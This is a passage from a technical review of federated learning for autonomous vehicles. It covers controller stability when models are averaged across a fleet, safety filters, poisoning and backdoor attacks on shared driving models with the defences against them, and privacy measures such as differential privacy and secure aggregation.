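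*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a minimum no-collision rate of 99.95% in validation before a learned driving policy is ready to implement, and tests its own method on more than 50,000 scenarios. The studies count collisions differently, but PALCAS's best collision rate of 2.45% is about 49 times the 0.05% this standard allows, which suggests that these systems are still far from use. Showing with reasonable confidence that a policy meets the standard takes about 6,000 scenarios without a single collision.

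### What simulated rarity leaves out

In the Hong Kong study, the traffic lights had failed in every episode. That is a sensible way to learn a difficult task, but it doesn't test learning from rare events. The clients had similar amounts of practice, so the study couldn't show whether lessons from one car's dangerous experience would be lost when its model was averaged with those of 999 ordinary cars. None of these studies directly tested whether a fleet can learn from one car's rare experience. Such a test would give one client in 1,000 a few recordings of an event, train as usual, and then put the other 999 cars into that event in a closed-loop simulation.

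Simulated emergencies are also simpler than real ones. At the Hong Kong junction, the simulator gave each car a coarse grid of its surroundings that showed which cells held a vehicle, along with that vehicle's speed and steering angle. No buildings blocked the car's view. PALCAS removed vehicles from the road after a collision, so no car had to avoid a wreck. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* names fog and snow as under-represented in training data. These conditions would affect what a car can see and how quickly it can stop.

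Small assumptions can change what a simulated car learns to treat as safe. PALCAS penalises a car for following too closely, using a formula for the gap it needs if the car in front brakes hard. The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and that both cars brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is only about 9.5 metres. If the car in front can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the gap rises to about 35 metres.

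Simulation also weakens the privacy argument for federated learning. A company that generates all the traffic itself can train on one computer without sharing anyone's recordings. Federated learning makes more sense if each client builds its simulator from private recordings, but none of these driving studies did that.

A designer can simulate only events they have thought of. Zhang's group started from a US government list of situations that lead to crashes, which covers only known dangers. The main advantage of real fleets over a simulator is that they can record events nobody anticipated. But a rule that gives extra weight to hard braking or failed traffic lights will miss an event that nobody thought to describe, and that event's share of the training will remain at one part in 100,000.

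## Whether one shared controller is stable on every vehicle

A shared controller can also fail in ordinary traffic if it suits most of the fleet but makes some cars oscillate. A controlled vehicle is stable if it settles back to its target after a small disturbance. Suppose a gust of wind slows a car by 0.5 metres per second. A stable controller shrinks the speed error towards zero, perhaps after some overshoot. If the controller is unstable, each correction leaves a larger error, and the speed swings increasingly widely until engine power, brakes or tyre grip limit it.

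In the simplest case, each step multiplies the error by a fixed number, and the car is stable if that number lies between −1 and 1. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the error, −0.5 halves it and switches its sign, and −1.2 switches its sign and makes it 20% larger. A controller that remembers earlier errors has several multipliers, some of which may be complex numbers, and all of them must have a magnitude below 1 for the car to be stable.

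A low training loss does not guarantee that a shared controller is stable on every vehicle. Suppose a speed error starts at 0.01 metres per second and grows by 5% each second. Over a one-minute recording, the mean squared error is about 0.006, half of what Zeng and colleagues report for their controller in stop-and-go traffic. After two minutes, the car is 3.5 metres per second off target. The loss can also stay low if only a few cars in the fleet are unstable.

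### The stability limit of the PID controller

With one decision per second and a constant target, the speed equation of Zeng and colleagues gives $e(t+1)=e(t)-u(t)$. Rearranging gives $u(t)=e(t)-e(t+1)$ and $u(t-1)=e(t-1)-e(t)$. Putting both into the PID rule leaves an equation that contains only errors:

$$e(t+1)+(K_p+K_i+K_d-2)\,e(t)+(1-K_p-2K_d)\,e(t-1)+K_d\,e(t-2)=0$$

To find the multipliers, try an error of the form $e(t)=z^t$. This works if

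$$P(z)=z^3+(K_p+K_i+K_d-2)z^2+(1-K_p-2K_d)z+K_d=0$$

When $z$ is large and negative, $P(z)$ is negative. If $P(-1)$ is positive, the curve must cross zero somewhere below −1, so the controller has a multiplier that makes the error grow. Stability therefore requires $P(-1)<0$, which simplifies to

$$2K_p+K_i+4K_d<4$$

If all three gains are positive, the other conditions of the standard test for cubic equations hold, so a fixed set of gains is stable exactly when this inequality holds.

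Zeng and colleagues use a sigmoid function to keep the gains positive. If the network doesn't rescale the function's output, the gains lie between 0 and 1, but the controller can still be unstable. With $K_p=0.9$, $K_i=0.5$ and $K_d=0.6$, the left side is 4.7. If the target speed rises by 1 metre per second, the errors at successive seconds are 1, −1, 1.1, −1.7, 1.8 and −2.5. After ten seconds the error is 7.6 metres per second, although a real car would reach the limits of its engine or brakes first. Of all combinations of gains between 0 and 1, 37.5% exceed the limit.

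Zeng and colleagues argue that stability follows from starting each car's training with parameters close to the target values, but their simulations start from random weights between 0 and 1. With sigmoid units throughout and no rescaling, such a network would typically set all three gains close to 1, which brings the left side close to 7. Training evidently improved the gains, since the controller tracked its targets in the published tests. But nothing in the loss or the DFP algorithm keeps the gains below the limit, and Zeng and colleagues leave designing for stability to future work.

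The one-second interval causes much of the difficulty. For an interval of $\Delta t$ seconds, the condition becomes

$$2K_p\Delta t+K_i\Delta t^2+4K_d<4$$

At ten decisions per second, the unstable gains above give about 2.6 and are stable.

### Averaging two stable controllers

In this speed model, the average of two stable sets of positive gains is always stable, because both sets satisfy the same linear inequality. But DFP's server averages the networks' parameters rather than the gains, so this guarantee doesn't apply to DFP.

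Even for linear controllers, averaging can destroy stability once a controller handles several quantities at once. Let $x$ hold two errors, and let each step change them according to $x'=(I-K)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $K$ is the controller's matrix of gains. Take two controllers:

$$K_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-4\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-4&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The first turns the errors $(a,b)$ into $(4b,0)$ and then into $(0,0)$. The second turns them into $(0,4a)$ and then into $(0,0)$. Both are stable and remove any error within two steps. For their average,

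$$I-\frac{K_1+K_2}{2}=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalues, the matrix equivalent of the multipliers, of 2 and −2. Errors of $(1,1)$ become $(2,2)$, then $(4,4)$, and exceed 1,000 after ten steps.

Control theorists have known for some time that the average of two stabilizing controllers may not be stabilizing. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives a case in which two controllers have finite cost but their average has infinite cost. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) gives a two-by-two example in which the midpoint between two stable controllers can be arbitrarily close to the edge of stability.

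A linear controller is the simplest kind of neural network, so these examples rule out any general guarantee that FedAvg preserves stability, though they don't show that it usually fails. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are far apart, whereas federated clients start each round from the same model. A small enough change to a stable linear controller leaves it stable, so if the starting model is stable and each client changes it only slightly, their average will be stable too. Clients that train longer between rounds can move too far from the starting model for this to hold.

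Switching between stable controllers can be unstable too. If a car alternates between $K_1$ and $K_2$ at every step, one of the errors grows sixteenfold every two steps. So if a network adjusts its gains while the car drives, checking each set of gains separately does not rule out instability caused by switching between them.

### Mass, tyres, brakes and delays

A controller that is stable on one vehicle may be unstable on another. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all cars have the same type of dynamics, and leave mixed fleets to future work.

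Their speed equation needs only one more factor to show what a difference in mass can do. Suppose a vehicle delivers $b$ times the acceleration the controller commands. With one decision per second, the stability condition becomes

$$b\,(2K_p+K_i+4K_d)<4$$

A delivery van's software might convert commanded acceleration into engine force by assuming a loaded mass of 3,000 kg. The empty van weighs 2,000 kg, so it accelerates 1.5 times as hard as commanded. If the gains in the bracket add up to 3, the van is stable when loaded but unstable when empty, because the extra acceleration raises the total to 4.5.

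Worn tyres and hot brakes instead reduce $b$, which in this model makes the car slow to respond rather than unstable.

Delay can also make a stable controller unstable. If the acceleration is simply $K_p$ times the error, each step multiplies the error by $1-K_p$, and the car is stable for any $K_p$ between 0 and 2. If the car responds one step late, the error follows

$$e(t+1)=e(t)-K_p\,e(t-1)$$

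and the car is stable only if $K_p$ is below 1. A controller with $K_p=1.5$ would therefore work on a car with quick brakes and oscillate on one with slow brakes.

Vehicles also differ in how they steer. At the same front-wheel angle and low speed, a car with a wheelbase of 2.5 m turns about 40% more sharply than a van with a wheelbase of 3.5 m. Manufacturers can calibrate each vehicle model to remove much of this difference for a shared controller, but load, wear and temperature change after calibration.

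### The guarantee for similar linear systems

The most relevant theory of stability in a mixed fleet comes from *Model-free Learning with Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*, which introduced the FedLQR algorithm. Each of $M$ vehicles has its own linear dynamics,

$$x_{t+1}=A^{(i)}x_t+B^{(i)}u_t$$

where the state $x$ might hold the errors in speed and spacing. The matrix $A^{(i)}$ describes how vehicle $i$ would move without commands, and $B^{(i)}$ how it responds to them. All the vehicles use the same controller, $u_t=-Kx_t$, and the aim is to minimise the average over the fleet of

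$$C^{(i)}(K)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right)$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for errors and for large commands. Because the sum never ends, a vehicle's cost is infinite if the controller is unstable on it. A finite average cost therefore shows that the controller is stable on every vehicle, which a loss measured on recorded trips of limited length cannot show.

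FedLQR limits how much the vehicles may differ:

$$\max_{i,j}\|A^{(i)}-A^{(j)}\|\le\epsilon_1,\qquad \max_{i,j}\|B^{(i)}-B^{(j)}\|\le\epsilon_2$$

Every round's shared controller is guaranteed to stabilise every vehicle if $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small enough and the training steps are short enough. The guarantee also covers the local versions that vehicles try between uploads. When vehicles have to estimate their gradients from trials, it holds only with high probability.

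The proof takes each round in turn, starting with a server controller that stabilises every vehicle in the fleet. Short local steps keep each vehicle's version close to the server's, and similar vehicles have similar gradients, so the averaged step lowers every vehicle's cost. Since the cost rises without limit towards the edge of the stable region, a controller whose cost has fallen must still be inside that region.

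Each vehicle needs fewer trials as the fleet grows. In a fleet of 100 similar vehicles, each needs roughly a hundredth of the trials it would need alone for the same accuracy. But adding vehicles does not remove the gap between the shared controller's control cost and the lowest cost possible on each vehicle. The bound on that gap grows with the square of the differences between vehicles.

The differences can also be too large for any shared controller to work. Suppose one system follows $x'=1.2x+u$ and another follows $x'=-1.2x+u$. With $u=-kx$, the first is stable only if $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2, and the second only if $k$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, so no single $k$ stabilizes both. In another example from the paper, the same command pushes two systems in opposite directions, and no shared controller works, however weak the command's effect is. Something similar would happen in a fleet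 if one vehicle model's software treated a left turn as positive and another's treated it as negative.

FedLQR's training requirements would be demanding on a road. Training must begin with a controller that already stabilises every vehicle, and each vehicle must measure its control cost while driving with deliberately altered gains to estimate the gradient. Engineers could run these trials on a test track or in a simulator, but customers' cars could not safely do them in traffic.

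### Noisy updates to a shared controller

FedLQR assumes that every update arrives intact. Rostami, Talebi and Kia (2026), in *Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication*, tested what happens when updates are noisy or lost. They simulated ten underwater vehicles sharing a controller with 108 gains. The vehicles' mass, damping, thruster delay and other properties differed from a standard design by up to 20%. Their alternative, ResiFedLQR, sends each update as many separate numbers, each summarising the gradient in a random direction, so a lost packet removes only a small part of the update.

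The table shows the share of 35 combinations of step size and packet loss in which training stayed stable. A noise level of 1 means the typical error in a received number is as large as a typical gradient entry at the start of training.

| Noise level | FedLQR | ResiFedLQR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 23% | 66% |
| 3 | 9% | 63% |
| 4 | 0% | 63% |

ResiFedLQR's advantage came mainly from stronger signals. Ordinary gradient entries sent with the same average transmit energy tolerated about as much noise as ResiFedLQR. Each combination had only eight runs, so even zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

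A digital mobile link normally discards a damaged packet rather than delivering wrong numbers, so in a car fleet this kind of noise is more likely to come from compression. In the earlier example of one-bit updates, the random error in each reading is about 1.7 times as large as the change it represents, so a round with few participants could push the controller out of the stable region.

In the same experiment, the best shared controller kept every vehicle's cost within 0.3% of that vehicle's optimum, despite the differences of up to 20%. One learned controller also worked on a more realistic nonlinear model of the vehicle, where it cut the cost of a 15-second manoeuvre from 13.4 to 6.8.

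The theorem behind ResiFedLQR did not cover these runs, because it applies only to much larger fleets. Rostami and colleagues also note that engineers can't calculate the safe step size when the vehicles' dynamics are unknown, so they have to tune it by trial and error.

### Real vehicles are nonlinear

A linear model describes a car well only near one operating condition, because air resistance grows with the square of speed and a tyre that is already sliding gives little extra grip when the wheel turns further. A guarantee for gentle corrections at 20 metres per second may therefore not apply to an emergency swerve at 35.

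Some extensions relax other assumptions but keep the dynamics linear. *Multitask LQG Control* (2026) studies a shared controller for systems whose state is only partly observable, as is common in cars, which don't measure tyre grip directly. Differences between the systems again limit how close the shared controller comes to each one's optimum. *Personalized Rollout Allocation for Federated LQR Policy Optimization under Heterogeneous Process Noise* (2026) studies identical systems subject to different disturbances.

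*Federated Nonlinear System Identification* (Tupe, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) covers nonlinear systems, including pendulums and quadrotors. The clients jointly learn a model of how the system moves, and the model converges faster with more clients. An engineer could use the model to design a controller, but the convergence result does not guarantee that the controller would be stable.

One way to prove that a single nonlinear system is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If it falls from every state in a region, the system cannot drift away from the target. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes several methods that train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and then formally verify the result. However,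 *MSACL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning methods of this type still have difficulty with complex tasks such as making a quadrotor follow a path. A Lyapunov function depends on the vehicle's dynamics, so a mixed fleet would need either one function that works for every vehicle type or a separate check for each.

Steering networks that imitate drivers face a related problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation errors can grow exponentially, using two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, and the recordings don't reveal which system the learner will control. Both systems would settle if the learner did nothing, but a smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the experts closely must destabilise one of the systems. A steering network trained on recordings from several types of vehicle could have the same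 problem if its inputs don't identify the vehicle it is steering.

None of this work proves that an averaged neural network will stabilise a fleet of different nonlinear vehicles.

### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

A line of cars may be unstable even if each car is stable alone. When the first car slows slightly, each following car may slow a little more than the one ahead, and a car far behind may have to brake hard. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow from one car to the next. String stability matters most for platoons, which engineers expect to improve traffic flow and save fuel, as Weber and colleagues note.

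The PID rule can cause this growth with quite gentle gains. Suppose each car's target is the current speed of the car in front, with no correction for the gap, and the gains are $K_p=0.5$, $K_i=0.1$ and $K_d=0$. The stability sum is 1.1, far below 4. A slow oscillation in the leader's speed reaches the next car multiplied by the size of

$$T(z)=\frac{(K_p+K_i)z-K_p}{z^2+(K_p+K_i-2)z+1-K_p},\qquad z=e^{i\omega}$$

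where $\omega$ is the oscillation's frequency in radians per second. For an oscillation that repeats every 20 seconds, the result is 1.27, so each car swings 27% more than the one in front. If the leader's speed varies by 0.5 metres per second either way, the tenth follower's varies by about 5.3.

Choosing better gains does not remove the problem, because for very slow oscillations the multiplier is approximately $1+\omega^2/K_i$, which is above 1 for every positive $K_i$. A planner can prevent the growth by also using the gap, keeping a longer distance or smoothing the target speed. Stability along a line of cars therefore depends on the planner as well as the controller.

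A test on one car would probably miss this. In the example, the first follower's speed error never exceeds 0.31 metres per second, within the 0.5 limit Zeng and colleagues cite. They warn that abrupt speed changes can endanger the cars in front and behind, but their tracking tests don't measure how a disturbance passes from car to car.

Sharing a controller may worsen instability. Cars in a line that have the same global model and similar dynamics all amplify the same frequency most, whereas cars with different controllers may each amplify a different one.

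### Limiting what a learned controller can do

Engineers can add safeguards that don't depend on the learned controller being right, the simplest of which, for the speed controller, is a limit on the gains. Before each decision, the car computes $2K_p+K_i+4K_d$. If the result is above 3, the car scales all three gains down by the same factor until the result equals 3. The unstable gains of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 would become about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.38. In the simple speed model, each fixed set of gains is then stable on any vehicle that responds up to a third more strongly than commanded. The limit doesn't guarantee stability when there are delays or when the gains change rapidly.

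A safety filter checks the command itself by predicting where that command would take the car. If the car could no longer avoid a collision from there, the filter substitutes a safer command. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the rear car's learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The filter assumes that the front car starts braking now at 8 metres per second squared, and that the rear car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 metres per second squared.

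The front car needs $25^2/(2\times8)=39.1$ m to stop. The rear car travels 2.5 m while it accelerates to 25.2 metres per second and 5.0 m before its brakes respond, and then needs

$$\frac{25.2^2}{2\times6}=52.9\text{ m}$$

to stop. Its total is 60.5 m, so it needs a gap of at least 21.4 m. The filter allows the acceleration at 30 m and would reject it at 20 m.

This check also depends on the vehicle. If a heavy load and worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 47.9 m. A filter still set to 6 m/s² would approve the command with the car almost 18 m too close. A fleet therefore has to base any shared braking figures on the vehicle that brakes least effectively, or have each car estimate its own braking ability.

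A fallback controller takes over when a monitor detects large oscillations, implausible commands or repeated interventions by the filter. It is usually simpler than the learned controller, so engineers can verify it for each type of vehicle. It has to take over while the car still has enough room and grip to recover.

Neither safeguard helps if the car's sensors miss an obstacle, because the braking check then uses the wrong gap. A filter that accounts for only the car in front can also brake so hard that the car behind hits it. Repeated switching between the learned controller and the fallback can cause new oscillations, just as alternating between $K_1$ and $K_2$ does. If a car trains on drives in which the filter changed the commands, its recordings need to label the filter's actions. Otherwise, the training may credit the learned controller with a safe stop that the filter made.

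## Faulty and hostile updates, and privacy

The safeguards at the end of the last section act while the car is driving and do not keep bad data out of training. The server can do little to keep it out either, because it receives only parameters. Suppose a car's speed sensor reads 10% low. The car records 18 metres per second when it is doing 20, so its data show it repeatedly falling short of its target speed, and its local model learns to accelerate harder. The server receives the resulting update as a list of numbers, like any other update. Mislabelled data and deliberate tampering can enter the global model in the same way.

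The digital signatures that Salehi and colleagues attached to every update don't solve this problem, because a car with a broken sensor can still produce a valid signature.

One bad client can do more damage in a small federation than in a large one. In *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ben Chaabene (2026) used three small model cars and found that wrong labels on one cut the shared model's accuracy by 20%. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 vehicles that learned, without a server, to recognise malicious safety messages. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74 when 25 vehicles had all their labels reversed, and to 0.53, little better than guessing, when 70 did. The errors spread from neighbour to neighbour over several hops. Demir and colleagues reversed the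 labels on the vehicles that had learned best alone, so the same number of random faults would probably do less harm.

### General degradation and hidden faults

Poisoning is deliberately corrupting a shared model through its training. Some attacks make the model worse at everything. An engineer can detect this with an ordinary test and go back to an earlier version.

A hidden fault, or backdoor, is harder to find. The model drives normally until a particular condition, the trigger, appears, and then it does something wrong. Like a failure on rare events, a backdoor may barely change the average test score, and it doesn't change the score at all if no test image contains the trigger. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a backdoor can also persist after the attackers stop taking part.

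Hidden faults can also arise by accident. If many cars have a radar that misreads distances in heavy rain, the global model could learn to brake late in the rain, and a test on dry roads would miss it.

### Combining updates that may be wrong

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can shift the result. Suppose five cars with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one parameter. Four send 0.08, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14. The table shows the combined change when the fifth car is faulty and sends 5.00, and when it sends a valid update of 0.60 after recording an emergency stop.

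| Rule | Faulty car sends 5.00 | Honest car sends 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Median (the middle value) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, average the rest) | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Distance filter (described below) | 0.113 | 0.113 |

The distance filter keeps an update only if more than half of all the updates, including that one, lie within 0.05 of it. The filter then averages the updates it keeps. Krum, another distance rule, selects the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. Here it selects 0.12.

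All three robust rules in the table protect the model from the faulty car. But they give the same results when the fifth car is honest, so the model learns nothing from the emergency stop. Plain averaging dilutes rare experience, as described earlier, but keeps some of it. Robust aggregation also counteracts methods such as FedRAW, which give extra weight to clients with unusual data, the ones a filter is most likely to reject.

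### Garg and colleagues' tests on predicted paths

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on a network that predicts the car's path from a camera image. The images came from Zenseact's open dataset, which was recorded in 14 European countries. Four of the 40 clients were malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random for each of 30 rounds.

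The researchers tried eight defences. Some compare updates with one another or with one the server computes, while others test each update on labelled images that the server holds. The table gives the average path error over the last ten rounds, where lower is better. FLStealth, an attack the researchers designed, degrades the whole model while keeping the malicious updates close to honest ones.

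| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Hidden fault, ordinary images | Hidden fault, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 342 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 | – | – |
| Multi-Krum (averages six typical updates) | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million | – | – |
| PCA Defence (compares simplified updates) | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| FLTrust (compares with the server's own update) | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
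| LFR (drops updates that worsen the combined model) | 3.06 | 42.5 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence (drops updates that test badly alone) | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion (the better of the last two) | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

The enormous errors mean that the model had become useless. Only the last two defences kept the error close to normal under FLStealth, and both need labelled driving data at the server. Krum limited the damage but raised the error by 14% even without an attack.

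Random client selection may explain part of the trimmed mean's failure. The trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest values, so if three malicious clients pushed the same way, at least one of their values could remain in the average. The chance of drawing three or more malicious clients in a given round is about 4%, but the chance of doing so at least once in 30 rounds is about 72%.

The hidden fault made the predicted path turn right when a certain pattern was in view. Without a defence, it raised the error on ordinary images from 3.11 to 3.19, a change that an engineer could easily attribute to chance. None of the defences fully removed the fault. Multi-Krum has the smallest gap between the last two columns, but its predicted paths still turned when the pattern appeared.

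Even the error on images with the trigger understates the change, because the fault moved only the last five of the path's 17 points. If those five points account for all of the 0.33 increase, their error rose by about 1.1. They lie roughly 100 metres or more ahead of the car. The test was open-loop, so it does not show whether a car that keeps replanning would leave its lane.

Some choices in the experiment favoured the defences. The researchers gave them the correct number of malicious clients and divided the images among the clients at random, which Garg and colleagues call unrealistic. Random division makes honest updates similar to one another, so outliers are easier to detect. In a fleet with separate motorway and city cars, a filter would have to accept a wider range of updates or reject more honest ones.

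### A defence for cars that learn by trial

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, published in July 2026, tests defences in a closed loop. Its simulator is a digital twin (a virtual copy) of a stretch of motorway near Baltimore that the researchers filmed with drones. Ten agents, two of them malicious, learned to control the acceleration of a car driving between two others.

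The paper's defence, SecApp, combines updates in three steps:

1. The server applies a distance filter like the one in the five-car example.
2. It selects the most central of the remaining updates.
3. It measures how far that update lies from the previous round's combined update. It then averages all the updates that lie no more than ten times as far away.

The researchers tested SecApp and 11 other rules against eight attacks. Every rule achieved a 100% no-collision rate when nobody attacked.

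| Rule | Attacks with no collisions | Lowest no-collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 of 8 | 8.4% |
| Median | 4 of 8 | 7.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 4 of 8 | 7.1% |
| Krum | 3 of 8 | 1.7% |
| FLAME (grouping, size limits and noise) | 5 of 8 | 8.9% |
| SecApp | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Every result in this comparison is either 100% or below 15%. This suggests that most of the 50,000 test scenarios depend on the same basic skill, such as braking when the car ahead brakes. If so, they provide less independent evidence than 50,000 scenarios testing different skills would.

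SecApp's performance also depends on its filter distance. With a distance of 1 it stopped every attack, but with a distance of 5 one attack cut the no-collision rate to 34.6%. A distance of 0.1 cut the rate to 82.14% even without an attack, because the filter discarded too many honest updates. Even at the chosen setting, SecApp wrongly rejected 2.5% of honest agents when nobody attacked and up to 3.8% under attack. These averages don't show whether the rejected agents were the ones that had met something unusual. SecApp's guarantee requires fewer than half of the agents to be malicious, and performance fell sharply when more than half were.

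SecApp also kept the success rate of three hidden-fault attacks below 4%. These attacks were easier to notice than the one in the path-prediction study. With plain averaging, they cut the no-collision rate to between 13.5% and 27.4%, which an ordinary driving test would have exposed.

### Other recent defences

A rule that does well on one task can fail on another. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compared 14 rules for training a traffic-light classifier with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The trimmed mean stayed above 98% accuracy under all seven attacks and FLAME stayed above 99%, but both failed under several attacks in the driving simulation. Plain averaging did well under six attacks but fell from 99.74% to 51.30% under the seventh. The defences FoolsGold and CONTRA reached only 51.20% accuracy with no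 attack. The seventh attack included a hidden fault, so high overall accuracy does not prove that a defence removed it.

Ben Chaabene's defence, FALCON, checks for anomalies in each car, has the cars vote on one another's updates, and then looks for suspicious patterns at the server. It identified more than 90% of the bad updates and cut the attack's success rate to below 5%. The experiment used three model cars, so it is weak evidence of how FALCON would perform in a large fleet.

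Removing the server can limit how far a hidden fault spreads. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), attacks on 10 vehicles fooled the network's models about 20% of the time on average, compared with 90% for attacks on 70 vehicles. But without a server, no single computer can compare all the updates.

### What an update reveals

Inspecting updates creates a privacy problem, because an update can reveal the data behind it. In the simplest case, a model predicts $\hat y=wx+b$ from one recorded value $x$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. The gradients are

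$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=(\hat y-y)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}=\hat y-y$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$. If a car sends gradients of 36 and 2, the server can calculate that it was travelling at 18 metres per second. If the car averages the gradients from several samples, this simple division no longer recovers the value of $x$ for any one sample.

For larger networks, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which searches for an image that would have produced the observed update. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early work recovered training data almost perfectly from shallow networks. It adds that these methods do not transfer easily to cars that learn by trial and error, because the reconstructed sequence of states and actions may be physically impossible.

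Reconstructing camera images from modern networks is difficult. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested three object detectors against a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. All three resisted the attack when clients trained normally, but one became vulnerable when clients used a setting meant for running a finished model. They consider reconstruction improbable in modern, well-optimised systems, even when a client trains on a single image. FedAvg makes reconstruction harder still because the attacker has to account for several training steps at once (*NL-SME*, 2025).

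This conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already know what the images are likely to look like. The second exclusion matters for driving because images of street scenes are widely available. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses an image generator trained on public data to narrow the search for the training images, and applies the attack to updates that contain only adapters. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that information can also build up over many rounds.

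An attacker may be able to learn private information without images. In the route-choice simulation of Salehi and colleagues, an attacker at the roadside unit tried to work out which of ten roads each car had started from. For a real driver, that could be the road where they live. After 100 rounds of unprotected updates, the attacker was right 91% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Regulators have acted on such risks. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model together. The privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might expose patient data, and the project was not extended. The authority has since come to view federated learning more favourably, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

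### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what an update can reveal by adding randomness before the car sends it. If a parameter could have the value $w$ or $w'$, the probability of any message $m$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(m\mid w)\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(m\mid w')$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\epsilon=0.3$, no message is more than 1.35 times as likely under one value as under another. At that setting, the attacker's success rate in guessing the starting road fell from 91% to 22% with independent one-bit noise and to 30% with paired noise.

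The noise makes the model worse. The table shows average travel times when every car took part in every round. Without noise, the average was 111.8 seconds.

| $\epsilon$ | Paired one-bit noise | Independent one-bit noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165.3 s | 206.6 s | 412.8 s |
| 1 | 144.7 s | 187.7 s | 226.2 s |
| 5 | 125.7 s | 138.3 s | 164.6 s |

With Gaussian noise at $\epsilon=0.3$, 22.8% of cars reached their destination in time, compared with 89.8% without noise. Paired noise lowers this share less because the random errors of two cars partly cancel.

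These guarantees cover one parameter in one round, and the model has 29,653 parameters. Salehi and colleagues also calculate the noise needed to protect a complete upload with $\epsilon=1$. After averaging uploads from 50 cars, the typical error in each parameter would be about 4.8, but the method limits each parameter's change to 0.02 per round. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2.8 million cars in each round. By this calculation, strong protection for a whole upload is practical only with a very large fleet or a much smaller model.

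### Masking individual updates

Secure aggregation hides each update but lets the server compute the sum. Suppose cars A, B and C have updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. With secrets of 7 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C, the server receives

$$0.10+7+3=10.10,\qquad 0.12-7+5=-1.88,\qquad 0.14-3-5=-7.86$$

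Nothing useful can be learned from the individual numbers, but they add up to 0.36, the correct total. Because the masks cancel exactly, the method does not reduce accuracy in principle.

Masking is difficult on a mobile network because the masks cancel only if every upload arrives. If C drives into a tunnel, the server gets a total of 8.22 instead of 0.22, and the other cars have to help the server remove C's masks. Masking also works poorly with methods such as FedPGT, where each car sends a different selection of entries, because a mask cancels only where both cars send the same entry. Even with masking, the total reveals something about the data, especially if only a few cars contribute.

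### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Secure aggregation prevents the server from using most of the defences described above, because a median, a trimmed mean or a distance filter needs the individual updates. In the five-car example, the server would receive only the total of 5.45. It might notice that the total was unusually large, but it could not tell which car was responsible.

One compromise is to inspect the updates without revealing them. In secure multiparty computation, each car splits its update into random-looking pieces and sends them to separate servers, which jointly apply the filter and reveal only the combined result. Mia and Amini ran FLTrust this way. FLTrust had kept at least 98.18% accuracy under every attack tested, but the secure protocols slowed convergence for both FLTrust and plain averaging. FLTrust also needs reference data at the server, and the privacy guarantee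 fails if too many servers share their pieces.

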